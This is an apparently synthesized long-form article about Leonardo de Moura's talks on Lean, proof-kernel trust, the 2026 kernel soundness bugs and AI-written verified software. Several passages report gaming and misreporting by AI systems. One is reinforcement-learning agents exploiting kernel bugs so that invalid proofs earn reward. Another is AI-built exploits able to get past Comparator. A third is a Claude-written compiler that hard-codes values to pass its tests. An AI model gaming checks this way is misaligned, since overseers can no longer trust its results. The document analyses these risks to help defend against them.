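# Leonardo de Moura's keynotes, talks and interviews on Lean, AI and the future of mathematics

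## Lean and the talks of 2023 to 2025: checked proofs let strangers work together

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write mathematical proofs in it, and a computer checks every step. Leonardo de Moura, a Brazilian computer scientist, began it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean has more users than any older proof assistant, including Coq, Isabelle and Mizar, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The foundation is not neutral, because it helps pay for Lean's development.

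De Moura is also Lean's most frequent public spokesman. From 2023 through 2025 he spoke to mathematicians, logicians, security engineers, machine-learning researchers and the general public. He made much the same argument to all of them, that once a machine has checked a proof, nobody needs to trust the person who wrote it, so people who have never met can build on each other's work.

### From Z3 to Lean

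De Moura studied in Rio de Janeiro and wrote his thesis on static analysis, which looks for properties of a program without running it. His first job was at SRI International, a research institute in California. He told Gigante (2026), in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, that he learned about SMT solvers there and built one. An SMT solver takes a set of logical constraints and automatically decides whether any values satisfy all of them. Microsoft hired him in 2006 to write another, which became Z3. He worked on Z3 for seven years and on Lean for the next ten, then moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2023.

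Z3 was very good at finding bugs. Suppose a path through a program leads to a security hole, and nobody knows whether an attacker can reach it. An engineer writes constraints describing an input that would follow that path. Z3 then either returns such an input, which demonstrates the bug, or reports that none exists. Microsoft's testing tool SAGE used Z3 to find thousands of defects.

Proving that a program has no bugs is harder. The statements cover every input and every array, and no algorithm can settle all statements that general. Z3 relied on rules of thumb that its developers had coded by hand, and it often ran out of time. In The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, a podcast interview, de Moura recalls users complaining that they knew the proof themselves and could not see why Z3 didn't find it. A colleague at Amazon found that even a successful proof could fail after "A and B" was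 rewritten as "B and A". In *Lean*, a talk on the project's past and future, de Moura (2025) likewise complained that small edits to a program's code could make a proof fail.

De Moura thought Z3's problem was that it offers users only one proof step, "solve". If that step fails, there is almost nothing else to try. Lean keeps the automation but lets users break an argument into steps as small as necessary. De Moura also wanted Lean to be smaller and simpler than Z3, which is how he explained the name in 2013 to Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon who became Lean's first user.

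### How Lean checks a proof

In an ordinary programming language, a type describes a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a value (a "term") of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the claimed type, a kind of check compilers have done for decades.

De Moura explains this with odd numbers. The definition, as it stands in de Moura's *Lean* (2026), a set of slides for the University of Minnesota, is one line:

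```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
```

`odd 3` is a type, and a term of that type pairs a number *k* with a proof that 3 = 2*k* + 1. Lean accepts 1 as the number but rejects 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. Lean's underlying theory is called dependent type theory because the statement to be proved depends on the number chosen. De Moura says that a rival foundation, higher-order logic, would have been much easier to implement, but Avigad persuaded him that it would never attract mathematicians who work with abstract structures.

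Large terms are tedious to write by hand, so Lean has tactics, commands that transform the current goal and build the term in the background. The example below proves that the square of an odd number is odd, using the tactics de Moura used in his 2025 talks. After each tactic is what remains to be proved, with any assumptions before the ⊢ sign and the goal after it.

```
theorem square_of_odd_is_odd : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
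  -- ⊢ odd n → odd (n * n)
  intro ⟨k₁, e₁⟩
  -- e₁ : n = 2 * k₁ + 1  ⊢ odd (n * n)
  simp [e₁, odd]
  -- ⊢ ∃ k, (2 * k₁ + 1) * (2 * k₁ + 1) = 2 * k + 1
  use 2 * k₁ * k₁ + 2 * k₁
  -- ⊢ (2 * k₁ + 1) * (2 * k₁ + 1)
  --     = 2 * (2 * k₁ * k₁ + 2 * k₁) + 1
  linarith
  -- no goals
```

The `intro` step assumes that *n* is odd and names the two things this assumption supplies, the number k₁ and the equation. `simp`, the simplifier, replaces *n* by 2k₁ + 1 and unfolds the definition of "odd". The goal is now to produce a suitable *k*, and `use` supplies one. Choosing *k* is the only step that takes any thought. The rest is arithmetic. Both sides multiply out to 4k₁² + 4k₁ + 1, and `linarith` completes the proof.

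A bug in a tactic doesn't matter much, because a small separate program, the kernel, checks the finished term the tactic produces against the theorem's statement. De Moura says a fast kernel takes about 5,000 lines of code. He admits that kernels have bugs too, and points worried users to independent kernels. Because of this check, anyone can write new tactics without endangering other people's proofs, and it was mathematicians using Lean, rather than de Moura, who wrote the tactic `linarith`.

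They also wrote Mathlib, the shared library of formalized mathematics. A proof about odd numbers needs almost no groundwork, but a theorem from current research may rest on hundreds of earlier definitions, which somebody must first write in Lean. Mathlib had 40,000 lines when work on the present version of Lean began in 2018. By November 2025 it had two million lines, from more than 650 contributors.

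### A community de Moura did not plan

De Moura built Lean to check software. In his Oxford lecture, *Formalizing the Future* (2025), he listed collaboration among the consequences that nobody, including him, had expected. For some years he was barely on speaking terms with the people using Lean to collaborate.

De Moura's *The Making of Lean* (2025), a talk he gave at the ItaLean meeting on 9 December 2025, is mostly a history of the project and is unusually candid. In 2017 the mathematicians moved their library into a separate repository, amid threats to split off their own version of Lean. De Moura says he saw them at the time as "a bunch of entitled brats". He then developed Lean 4 in private with Sebastian Ullrich, at first a student in Karlsruhe. He stayed away from the first two Lean Together meetings, the community's regular gathering, where Ullrich reported on Lean 4 in his place.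 De Moura attended in 2021 for the public announcement of Lean 4, "still bitter" by his own account, and told the users that the project needed success stories to survive.

When de Moura says that checked proofs let strangers work together, he is describing something he watched users do, partly against his wishes. It worked because Lean's kernel checked every proof the same way, whether or not the people involved were on good terms.

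Microsoft cancelled a post meant for Ullrich in 2022, and in early 2023 neither he nor de Moura knew whether anyone would keep funding Lean. In August 2023 they launched the Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO, a nonprofit with philanthropic funding for five years. The Simons Foundation's international arm gave $5 million. The FRO planned to have about seven staff by the end of 2023 and had around 20 two years later. It must become a self-supporting, permanent Lean Foundation by August 2028. De Moura works at AWS and is the FRO's chief architect, so he also uses his talks to appeal openly for users and funds.

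### The talks and the "trust bottleneck"

On 7 September 2023, a few weeks after the launch, de Moura addressed the Topos Institute, a mathematical research centre. In his slides, *Lean 4*, he wrote, "You don't need to trust me to use my proofs." If a proof passes the check, it doesn't matter who wrote it. In a Simons talk the same year, *Machine-Checked Proofs and the Rise of Formal Methods in Mathematics*, he called the need for such trust the "trust bottleneck" and machine-checked proof "the Ultimate Democratizer".

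Others have also noticed the bottleneck de Moura describes. No mathematician can check every result they rely on, so they trust authors they know and journals they respect. The mathematician Emily Riehl's slides, *proof paradigm*, cite the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky, who observed that a hard technical argument by a trusted author hardly ever gets checked in detail. This reliance on reputation lets errors by famous people survive and leaves correct work by unknown people unread.

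By the following autumn the talk had settled into a standard shape. De Moura's *Verified Collaboration* (2024), dated 11 October, has three parts: mathematics, software and AI. He took versions of it round the world in 2025:

- The Simons Presidential Lecture in New York was for local scientists and interested members of the public. The Simons Foundation's *Verified Collaboration* (2025), the announcement, promised a world where mathematicians, programmers and AI systems work together "with complete trust in each other's work". The lecture fell between 22 January, when the Simons Foundation (2025) announced the series, and early May: de Moura's own list, *Recent Presentations*, puts it before Oxford and the other talks of that spring.
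- At Oxford he gave a Strachey Lecture, one of the computer science department's distinguished lectures, sharing the afternoon with the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The university put the recording online on 15 May.
- On 12 May he spoke at HCSS, a conference on high-assurance software, where *Verified Collaboration* (2025) gave plenty of room to industrial projects. Four days later the Association for Symbolic Logic heard a version of *Verified Collaboration* (2025) without Amazon's access-control language or its machine-learning code.
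- In Seoul on 23 June, with *The Lean Theorem Prover and the Formalization of Mathematics* (2025), he stressed how formal proofs survive revision.
- For the AI for Math workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, ICML's *Formalizing the Future* (2025) carries the Oxford abstract word for word.
- At Cornell on 6 November he argued, in *Lean* (2025), that fear of mistakes holds up progress in mathematics and software alike.

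AI takes up far more of the later talks than the early ones, though the amount doesn't rise steadily. The Topos slides include one on AI, about experiments by OpenAI and Facebook. The Simons talk of 2023 ends with a short part on language models that "hallucinate" and a list of things AI might do with Lean. The October 2024 talk has about nine slides of text on AI, the HCSS talk three and the Cornell talk eight. After 2023 the amount seems to depend on the audience (at Oxford de Moura kept it short because Buzzard was about to cover it). The argument also changed, from trust between people in 2023 to trust between people and machines as well at Oxford, where he presented a checked proof as the "antidote to hallucinations".

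### Two exhibits: Scholze's theorem and Tao's constant

De Moura most often tells the story of the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, had a theorem whose proof he did not entirely believe. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it and suspected that nobody else had dared to look at the details. In November 2020 he challenged the users of proof assistants to formalize it, which means translating it into a language a computer can check.

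Johan Commelin led the team that took this on in Lean. In projects like this, an architect writes the statements of the intermediate results, or lemmas, into Lean and leaves their proofs blank. Volunteers fill in the proofs in any order. Someone working on one lemma needs only its statement and the statements of the lemmas it uses. Nobody has to review the volunteer's reasoning line by line, because Lean rejects any proof that doesn't establish the lemma.

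By May 2021 the team had finished checking the lemma that worried Scholze, with only minor corrections. Scholze wrote that one of these was "precisely the kind of oversight I was worried about", because the argument might have collapsed if the constants had been quite different from what he had claimed. The team finished checking the full theorem in July 2022. De Moura's favorite detail is that the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Commelin told de Moura that he could see only two steps ahead.

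It is a strong example, with two qualifications. On his 2023 slides, de Moura wrote that everyone expected the work to take years and that it took months. That is true of the critical lemma, but the whole challenge took about 20 months. On the same slides he credited "the Lean community and Scholze", and Scholze, whose proof it was, was available and helping. The experiment therefore shows that volunteers can divide up a proof at the edge of research without vouching for one another, but not whether they could have done it without the one person who knew the argument.

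Less famous people worked in a similar way on a later project. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers who sits on the Lean FRO's advisory board, had drawn up a map of all the lemmas needed for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Software engineers with a few free hours at weekends volunteered to prove them. These strangers made slow but steady progress working remotely. Then in June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought 57 young researchers to New York for two weeks. The work went much faster with people in one building, and they finished the remaining lemmas in the second week, working eight hours a day.

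De Moura's other favourite example comes from Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, and concerns updating a finished proof. Tao and collaborators had formalized a theorem in additive combinatorics, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which bounds how many copies of a tidy structure are needed to cover a set that is nearly closed under addition. Their bound contained the number 12, which a new paper then improved to 11. With a proof on paper, someone would have had to reread everything to see which steps relied on the old number. In an interview that de Moura quoted in Seoul, Tao explained that in Lean "you just in your headline theorem change a 12 to 11" and run the compiler. About 90% of the thousands of lines still worked, and Lean marked in red the few steps that did not.

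The 90% figure comes from conversation, and changing a constant is about the mildest revision a proof can undergo. A new definition near the bottom of a library would break much more. But Lean handles any revision the same way. It re-checks every term against its type, which may have changed, so it finds each broken step and confirms that the others still hold.

Neither example removes the need for trust entirely, although de Moura's closing line, that nobody need take a result "on faith", rather suggests that they do. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the theorem people think it is. De Moura raises this problem himself in the podcast, asking how anyone would know that a file labelled Fermat's Last Theorem does not prove something trivial. He answers that independent checkers can print out the statement and everything it depends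 on for a person to read. That is a good answer, but it requires a reader who understands the definitions.

*Accepted proofs* (2023), an essay on why mathematicians accept an argument, goes further and lists growing confidence in computer proofs among the "myths of objectivity", though it calls the work with Scholze extraordinary. That seems too harsh on the narrower claim that readers of a formal proof needn't rely on its author's reputation. They still have to trust the statement, the definitions and the kernel, but these are public and far shorter than the proof.

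### Did every medal-winning AI use Lean?

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students, became a standard test for AI in 2024. De Moura has used the results as evidence that serious AI mathematics relies on Lean. In a February 2026 essay, he wrote that every AI system to reach medal level had used Lean.

That is false. In his own Cornell slides three months earlier, he had reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold level in 2025 "using informal reasoning", meaning proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without Lean. He partly corrected the error in his Minnesota slides of March 2026, where the heading still has every AI system using Lean but the sentence below it limits the claim to systems that solved problems "with formal proofs". By May, in *Lean*, a talk on proofs as infrastructure for science, he had included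 that qualification in the main claim.

The qualified version holds for the three systems he lists: DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024), Aristotle from the startup Harmonic (2025) and ByteDance's Seed Prover (2025). But his further remark that none of the teams used a competing platform is too strong. Two programs earned DeepMind's 2024 silver, which was one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in its own formal language.

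De Moura has also been inconsistent about ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In March 2026 he told Gigante that it had won gold, but his slides from the same month list silver. According to a footnote in the Cornell slides, ByteDance earned silver in the competition and reached the gold standard only afterwards, so silver is correct for 2025. Harmonic was the company that won gold using Lean.

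AI's gold-level Olympiad results with prose proofs count against a stronger claim that listeners might take from these talks, that AI needs Lean to reason well. They do little to weaken the argument that trust is the bottleneck, because an Olympiad solution runs to a few pages and expert graders can read it in an afternoon. De Moura compares this with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose prose proof is over 200 pages long. Buzzard expects the formal proof to need more than a million lines on top of Mathlib. If an AI produced a new argument of that size, few people would be able and willing to referee it.

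## January to May 2026: whether the proof checker can be trusted

If people can't referee a million-line proof, they have to rely on the program that checks it. De Moura (2026) took this up in *The State of Lean*, his January talk at Lean Together. Most of the talk was an annual report on releases, funding and features, but towards the end he asked on the community's behalf, "How do I know I can trust a Lean proof?" He called it a fair question and admitted that if the kernel has bugs, "proofs mean nothing". His answer was "Don't trust us. Verify."

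### Many kernels instead of one

Lean's official kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, and according to de Moura only those lines have to be correct.

Users don't have to rely on those 8,000 lines either. Lean can export a finished proof as a text file that spells out every definition and proof term. Any program that implements Lean's rules can read the file and check the proof from scratch. Chris Bailey wrote one such program, nanoda, in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. De Moura argues that if one kernel has a bug, the others will catch it.

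The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, compares these programs. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, opened the discussion of it on 19 January (Breitner 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). He runs every kernel on the same exported files, some with valid proofs that a good kernel accepts, including the whole of Mathlib, and others with invalid proofs that it should reject. The files are very explicit (one user in Breitner's thread counted 572 lines for a single elementary fact about addition), but a machine can process them well enough. By late February, writing the tests had exposed faults in both nanoda and lean4lean. Breitner had also written a deliberately simple kernel and promised a drink to anyone who found a flaw in it.

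De Moura hopes that writing a Lean kernel will become a standard exercise in programming-language courses. The Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers in February, and seven kernels with 133 test cases in March. In late November it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one program, and 277 tests: 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. Some entries are written in COBOL, TeX and x86 assembly. Speed matters because people will skip a second check that takes hours. The fastest entry, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

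### Comparator: is this the theorem I asked for?

Even a kernel with no bugs can't protect readers from a file that misleads them about what its theorem states. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) gave a two-line example that doesn't rely on a kernel bug. The first line redefines "+" on the natural numbers to mean multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true in this file because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean's official tools at the time accepted the file and displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

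Comparator, a newer tool, deals with this kind of trick. The person who wants a proof writes a "challenge", a trusted Lean file with blanks in it. Each blank is the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a placeholder. At a Stanford symposium on 1 May, de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, used a challenge that asks for a number above 37:

```
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
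```

A solution fills in both blanks. Here `decide` tells Lean to settle the claim by calculation.

```
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

Comparator first builds both files in sandboxes, isolated environments where the solver's code can't touch the trusted files. It then exports both and compares the declarations. The solver may fill the blanks, but "37", "<" and everything else in the theorem must mean the same as in the challenge, so Rute's trick fails here. Next, Comparator checks which axioms the proof uses, because a solver could otherwise declare "37 < large" to be an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The official kernel checks the proof, and users can add nanoda as a second checker. The Lean project's own leaderboard for AI formalization uses Comparator to check submissions.

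### Can several kernels fail together?

De Moura says on his slide that if several kernels accept a proof, the chance of a bug affecting all of them is "very low". He gave some evidence in a March 2026 essay, *Who Watches the Provers?* In 2022 the official kernel had an arithmetic bug that nanoda did not share. He also reported two bugs in nanoda and seven kernel bugs in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), which people had found with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. The arithmetic bug shows that a second kernel can protect against an error in the first. The others show mainly that kernel bugs are more common than one might hope, and that AI has made them easier to find.

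Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose three kernels each wrongly accept a certain kind of bad proof with probability 1 in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three go wrong together with probability

(1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bad proof exploits a flaw common to all three. The probability becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

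which is about a thousand times higher. Adding seven more kernels with the same flaw makes almost no difference, because the total can't drop below 0.001. So nearly everything depends on how much the kernels have in common.

The kernels all share Lean's type theory, so a contradiction in it would let every kernel that implemented it correctly accept proofs of false statements. This is probably the smallest of the worries. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, and a formal proof of it then took about 20 work-years. Hales (2026) discusses the question "Is Lean reliable?" in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. He starts with a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner on the family of type theories to which Lean's belongs. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into such a type theory, and how to translate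 one dialect of it back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinities. A contradiction in that dialect would therefore imply a contradiction in the strengthened set theory, which few mathematicians expect.

But Werner's result is about rules on paper, and kernel authors work largely from the official kernel. Breitner remarked in January that they have little else to use as a specification. If the official kernel wrongly accepts something, someone writing a second kernel may mistake the error for a rule and reproduce it.

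Some checkers also reuse code from others. De Moura's slide lists lean4lean among the "independent kernel implementations", with "different approaches", but the Arena's page, *Checker "lean4lean"*, describes it as derived directly from the C++ kernel, likely to share some of its bugs and "not really an independent implementation". Another entry's page, *Checker "kiota"*, specifies "Not a nanoda fork", which suggests that the 36 entries represent rather fewer than 36 separate attempts.

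Proof checkers that share no code can still fail on the same difficult cases. In late November, nine of the Arena's entries accepted at least one invalid proof, making 29 such mistakes in total. If the mistakes had fallen at random across the 97 invalid proofs, most of the proofs would have got past no entry and hardly any would have got past more than two, but one got past six. Judging by their names, those six seem to include two pairs that are each versions of a single program, which would still leave four programs with the same flaw. More than half of the 29 mistakes involved nested data types, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, though the suite can only test for flaws that somebody has already thought of.

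### The summer of 2026

Nested data types also caused the most conspicuous failure. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple process on whole numbers. The official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that no sound kernel should accept, since every other statement follows from it. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour and published a postmortem. skybrian posted long excerpts from it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

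The two kernels had unrelated bugs, and one false proof exploited both. The bug in Bailey's kernel had been fixed about a week before anyone reported the one in the official kernel. lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its code for these types was ported from that kernel.

The postmortem concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. That is fair for honest mistakes, since nobody writing ordinary Lean could have triggered the official kernel's bug by accident. Lean's front end catches the bad term first. The conclusion is less reassuring about attackers. Multiplying the kernels' chances of accepting a false proof makes sense if a proof that gets past one has no particular tendency to get past the other. But an attacker looks for a proof that gets past both, and needs only some bug in each. The official kernel's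 bug could be exploited even through Comparator, so Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 urged anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

More faults followed in August, after people had begun looking hard for them. The table lists the July failure alongside three faults from Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026.

| Fault on the official kernel's side | Did nanoda catch the false proof? |
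|---|---|
| A missing check on nested data types (July) | No: an older version accepted it, through an unrelated bug |
| A faulty test of whether something is a proposition | No |
| Answers that depended on the order of earlier checks | Yes |
| A memory fault in the software that runs compiled Lean programs | Not affected |

The faulty test for propositions is the best evidence for a shared flaw, since both kernels accepted the same false proof. The developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug, even though it is a derivative kernel. That is an argument for running more than two kernels, since ancestry was a poor guide to which kernel would be right.

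The memory fault weakens de Moura's case for smallness, which rests on the claim that only 8,000 lines need to be correct. So do bugs, listed in the same notes, in old versions of an outside arithmetic library, which could lead Lean to wrong results in corner cases. The official kernel relied on both pieces of software, and neither is in the 8,000 lines. But a kernel written in another language, with another arithmetic library, could avoid these faults, so the August findings support de Moura's case for variety.

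Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the rival system Isabelle, wrote a post about the Collatz episode on Machine Logic, titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* He denied gloating and noted that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. His title is a good question, because anyone who writes a new kernel must also correctly implement every convenience that the kernel handles itself, including nested data types.

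### "AI safety infrastructure"

De Moura had expected at least part of this. On one of his Stanford slides in May, titled "The Kernel as AI Safety Infrastructure", he warned that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut". Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, rewarding the attempts that score well. If the score is whether Lean accepts a proof, an attempt that exploits a kernel bug earns the same reward as a real proof, and training makes the AI more likely to try it again. Even a bug that no mathematician would hit in a lifetime becomes serious when an AI makes millions of attempts.

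A week later, at the University of Washington, de Moura quoted Tao making the same point, that proof assistants must have no backdoors because reinforcement learning is so good at finding them. Below the quotation he wrote, "The kernel is the one thing they can't fake." In his February essay he had written that a proof "cannot be gamed".

Tao's remark is a warning, but de Moura's gloss turns it into a reassurance. Training relies on the output of a particular version of a checker, and two checkers accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. One can defend "cannot be gamed" as a claim about proofs, since a term that breaks the rules isn't a proof, but not as a claim about the programs that check them. Hales's point about set theory doesn't help here, because it concerns the rules rather than the code.

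AI systems can find these bugs. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, though it did not get past Comparator. In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the fault in the order of checks, which the company's internal models had found, and an OpenAI agent then built two exploits for it. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list a dozen kernel fixes and precautions, two of them for bugs that could get past Comparator if the user ran no outside kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI-written proof will get past Comparator and two days of expert scrutiny within a year.

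So the slide is right about the stakes, but "can't fake" is wrong, or at least premature. The slide also covers only part of AI safety, because a sound kernel can ensure that an AI is rewarded only for valid proofs but can't make it behave well at anything else. De Moura's remedy has since moved beyond relying on several kernels. In October he told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean had two verified checkers, with a third coming soon. A verified checker comes with a proof about its own code, which addresses programming mistakes directly rather than relying on different authors to make different ones. It still depends on the rules it implements and the machine it runs on.

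### What no kernel can check

A proof checker cannot tell whether a formal statement says what its writer meant. If whoever wrote the earlier challenge, which asked for a number above 37, wanted a prime but forgot to say so, 38 would still be a valid answer. Every sound kernel would correctly accept the proof, even though 38 is useless to the person who asked. In his May slides, de Moura calls the statement "the trust anchor" and says that AI will write proofs and even draft statements, but that reading the formal statement and confirming that it says what was meant "remains the human job".

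His example, in the interview with Gigante, is a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for more than 30 years. Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, solved it in December 2025, and Tao reviewed the result within days. Lean had already checked the proof, so by de Moura's account Tao only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture. That left Tao little to read, but the same check may be harder in other cases, because many of Erdős's problems can be stated in a few lines in elementary terms and few readers are as well qualified as Tao.

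This can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, describes a release whose main results are captured in twelve formal statements, compared with 249 pages of prose. A reader must also understand the definitions those statements use. The release gives its review status as "agent-reviewed", so AI agents had done the first round of what de Moura calls the human job.

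Some statements are much harder to read than Erdős's. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, together with a formal proof in Lean. A formal statement of the problem has to specify what counts as a solution, how smooth the starting flow and any outside force must be, and how quickly they fade with distance. If the person or AI writing it leaves out one condition, the proof may be valid but prove an easier theorem. In the comments on Computational Complexity's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a reader asked how much certainty the Lean proof gave. Someone replied that bugs seem to show up only in adversarial examples, and that a wrongly coded statement is the likelier problem. Somebody else thought "an unchecked AI swarm" might find a bug and exploit it. After July that is a reasonable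 worry. Up-to-date kernels can help prevent such exploits, but they can't detect a wrong statement.

De Moura and Lorica discussed proof mismatches in connection with Navier–Stokes in October. The Arena's tests now include a 1.5-gigabyte proof labelled "navier-stokes-euler", which 27 of the 36 entries accept. Those results are excellent evidence that the proof establishes its formal statement. Someone has to compare that statement with the one the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000 to find out whether it is the prize problem.

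## February to October 2026: proving that AI-written software is correct

Before anyone can prove that a program does what it should, someone must write down what it should do. The Navier–Stokes problem has the same difficulty, but the Clay Institute published an official statement of it, and most programs have no equivalent. De Moura had built Lean to prove programs correct, and this work became the focus of his talks in 2026 because of a colleague's experiment, which he said he would have called impossible six months earlier.

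### Claude rewrites zlib

zlib is a C library that compresses data and restores it, and countless programs contain a copy. In February Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, had Anthropic's Claude convert it to Lean. An essay of 28 February by de Moura, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression algorithm at its core.
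2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved theorems about the new program.
4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the first. This was unfinished when the essay appeared.

With shorter names and the size limit written as a power of two, the main theorem reads:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 2^30) :
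    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is the compression setting, and `h` is the assumption that the data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (1 GiB). Under that assumption, compressing the data and then decompressing it succeeds (`.ok`) and returns the original bytes.

On his Minnesota slides, de Moura wrote that this held "For every possible input", which leaves out the limit. The limit came from Claude's proof, not from compression itself. The proof relied on "fuel", a step counter that guarantees a function will stop, and Claude picked a bound good enough to finish the proof. De Moura predicted that such artifacts would disappear, and this one soon did. In slides for a June talk by Sebastian Ullrich (Lean 2026), the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem covers any data that fits.

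The theorem doesn't cover speed, memory use, or what `decompress` does with a damaged or malicious file that `compress` never produced. It doesn't even require compression, since a program whose `compress` and `decompress` both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Other theorems and the tests cover some of this, but speed has to be measured with benchmarks. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports one in which lean-zip, the Lean version, compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust implementation took 5.77. lean-zip used more memory, and other libraries were still faster. AI agents did most of the optimizing and had to keep the proof working throughout.

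De Moura says that Claude needed "minimal human guidance". That is fair, though on the podcast he also mentions "a very complicated prompt". According to a conference's account of a talk (AI Engineer, 2026), the first result took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof. In *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, Liang (2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions over the project's first two months.

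### Why cheap proofs would matter

De Moura built an argument on this experiment and repeated it in Minnesota, at the University of Washington and in interviews. AI writes code faster than people can review it. When he wrote the essay, Google and Microsoft were reporting that AI produced 25–30% of their new code, and some programmers had stopped reading the code they accepted. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, had survived two years of review even though a person wrote the code at human speed.

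Tests cover only some inputs, while a proof covers every input that meets the theorem's assumptions. An AI can also write code that passes its tests and does little else. De Moura's example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Claude agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could build real programs, but he says it hard-codes values to pass its tests.

None of that was new, but few people used proofs because they took too much work. In his interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura says that verifying a program normally took ten times as long as writing it. When the program changed, somebody had to repair proofs whose purpose everyone had forgotten. He had just asked an AI to rewrite some proofs so that he could change a Lean feature they relied on, and it succeeded even though he didn't know what the proofs were about.

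The best estimate of how much time AI saves comes from Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore. Sergey used Claude to verify the part of Move, a language for blockchain programs, that checks how code uses references to data. The work took 39,000 lines and 27 working days, against an estimated five or six months without AI. That is four or five times faster, but still substantial work. Sergey used models from early in the year, so the time saved has probably grown since.

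### A slow program as the specification

Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone must specify what the software should do, and many programmers would struggle to write that specification in logic. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests that "an inefficient program can be viewed as a specification". The user writes the simplest program that gives the right answer, even if it is slow. The AI then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same output.

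Suppose a website needs to know whether a list of email addresses contains a duplicate. The obvious method compares each address with all the later ones:

```
def hasDuplicate : List String → Bool
  | [] => false
  | x :: rest => rest.contains x || hasDuplicate rest

def fastHasDuplicate (xs : List String) : Bool := sorry

theorem fast_eq_slow (xs : List String) :
    fastHasDuplicate xs = hasDuplicate xs := sorry
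```

With a million addresses, `hasDuplicate` may need 500 billion comparisons. A program that first sorts the list, which puts duplicates side by side, needs about 20 million, but it is easier to get wrong, perhaps by skipping the last pair. The AI fills in both blanks, and the theorem rules out such mistakes, so a reader only has to read the slow program to know what the fast one computes.

In Minnesota, de Moura gave an example of his own. He wrote three lines that apply a function to every item in a tree, and the AI returned 70 lines of optimized code and proof.

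The method suits programs that have a simple right answer, but plenty of software doesn't have one. When a podcast host asked whether Lean was verified, de Moura said that for much of it "it's not even clear what the specification is", because users keep asking for changes. Office suites are probably at least as hard to specify.

### Radix, Cedar and SymCrypt

*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes de Moura's own experiment in March, in which ten Claude agents spent a weekend building Radix, a small programming language inside Lean. Each agent played a named expert. For example, "Xavier Leroy", named after the creator of the verified C compiler CompCert, handled verification strategy. De Moura wrote no code. The agents wrote about 7,400 lines and proved 52 theorems, including that Radix programs are memory-safe and that five optimizations preserve a program's result.

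One of those optimizations simplifies arithmetic. The agents correctly refused to replace *e* × 0 with 0, because calculating *e* might fail, for example by reading past the end of an array, and the replacement would hide the failure. But the theorem on the slide would have allowed the replacement. It guarantees only that if the original program runs without failing, the optimized one gives the same result, so it doesn't cover programs that fail.

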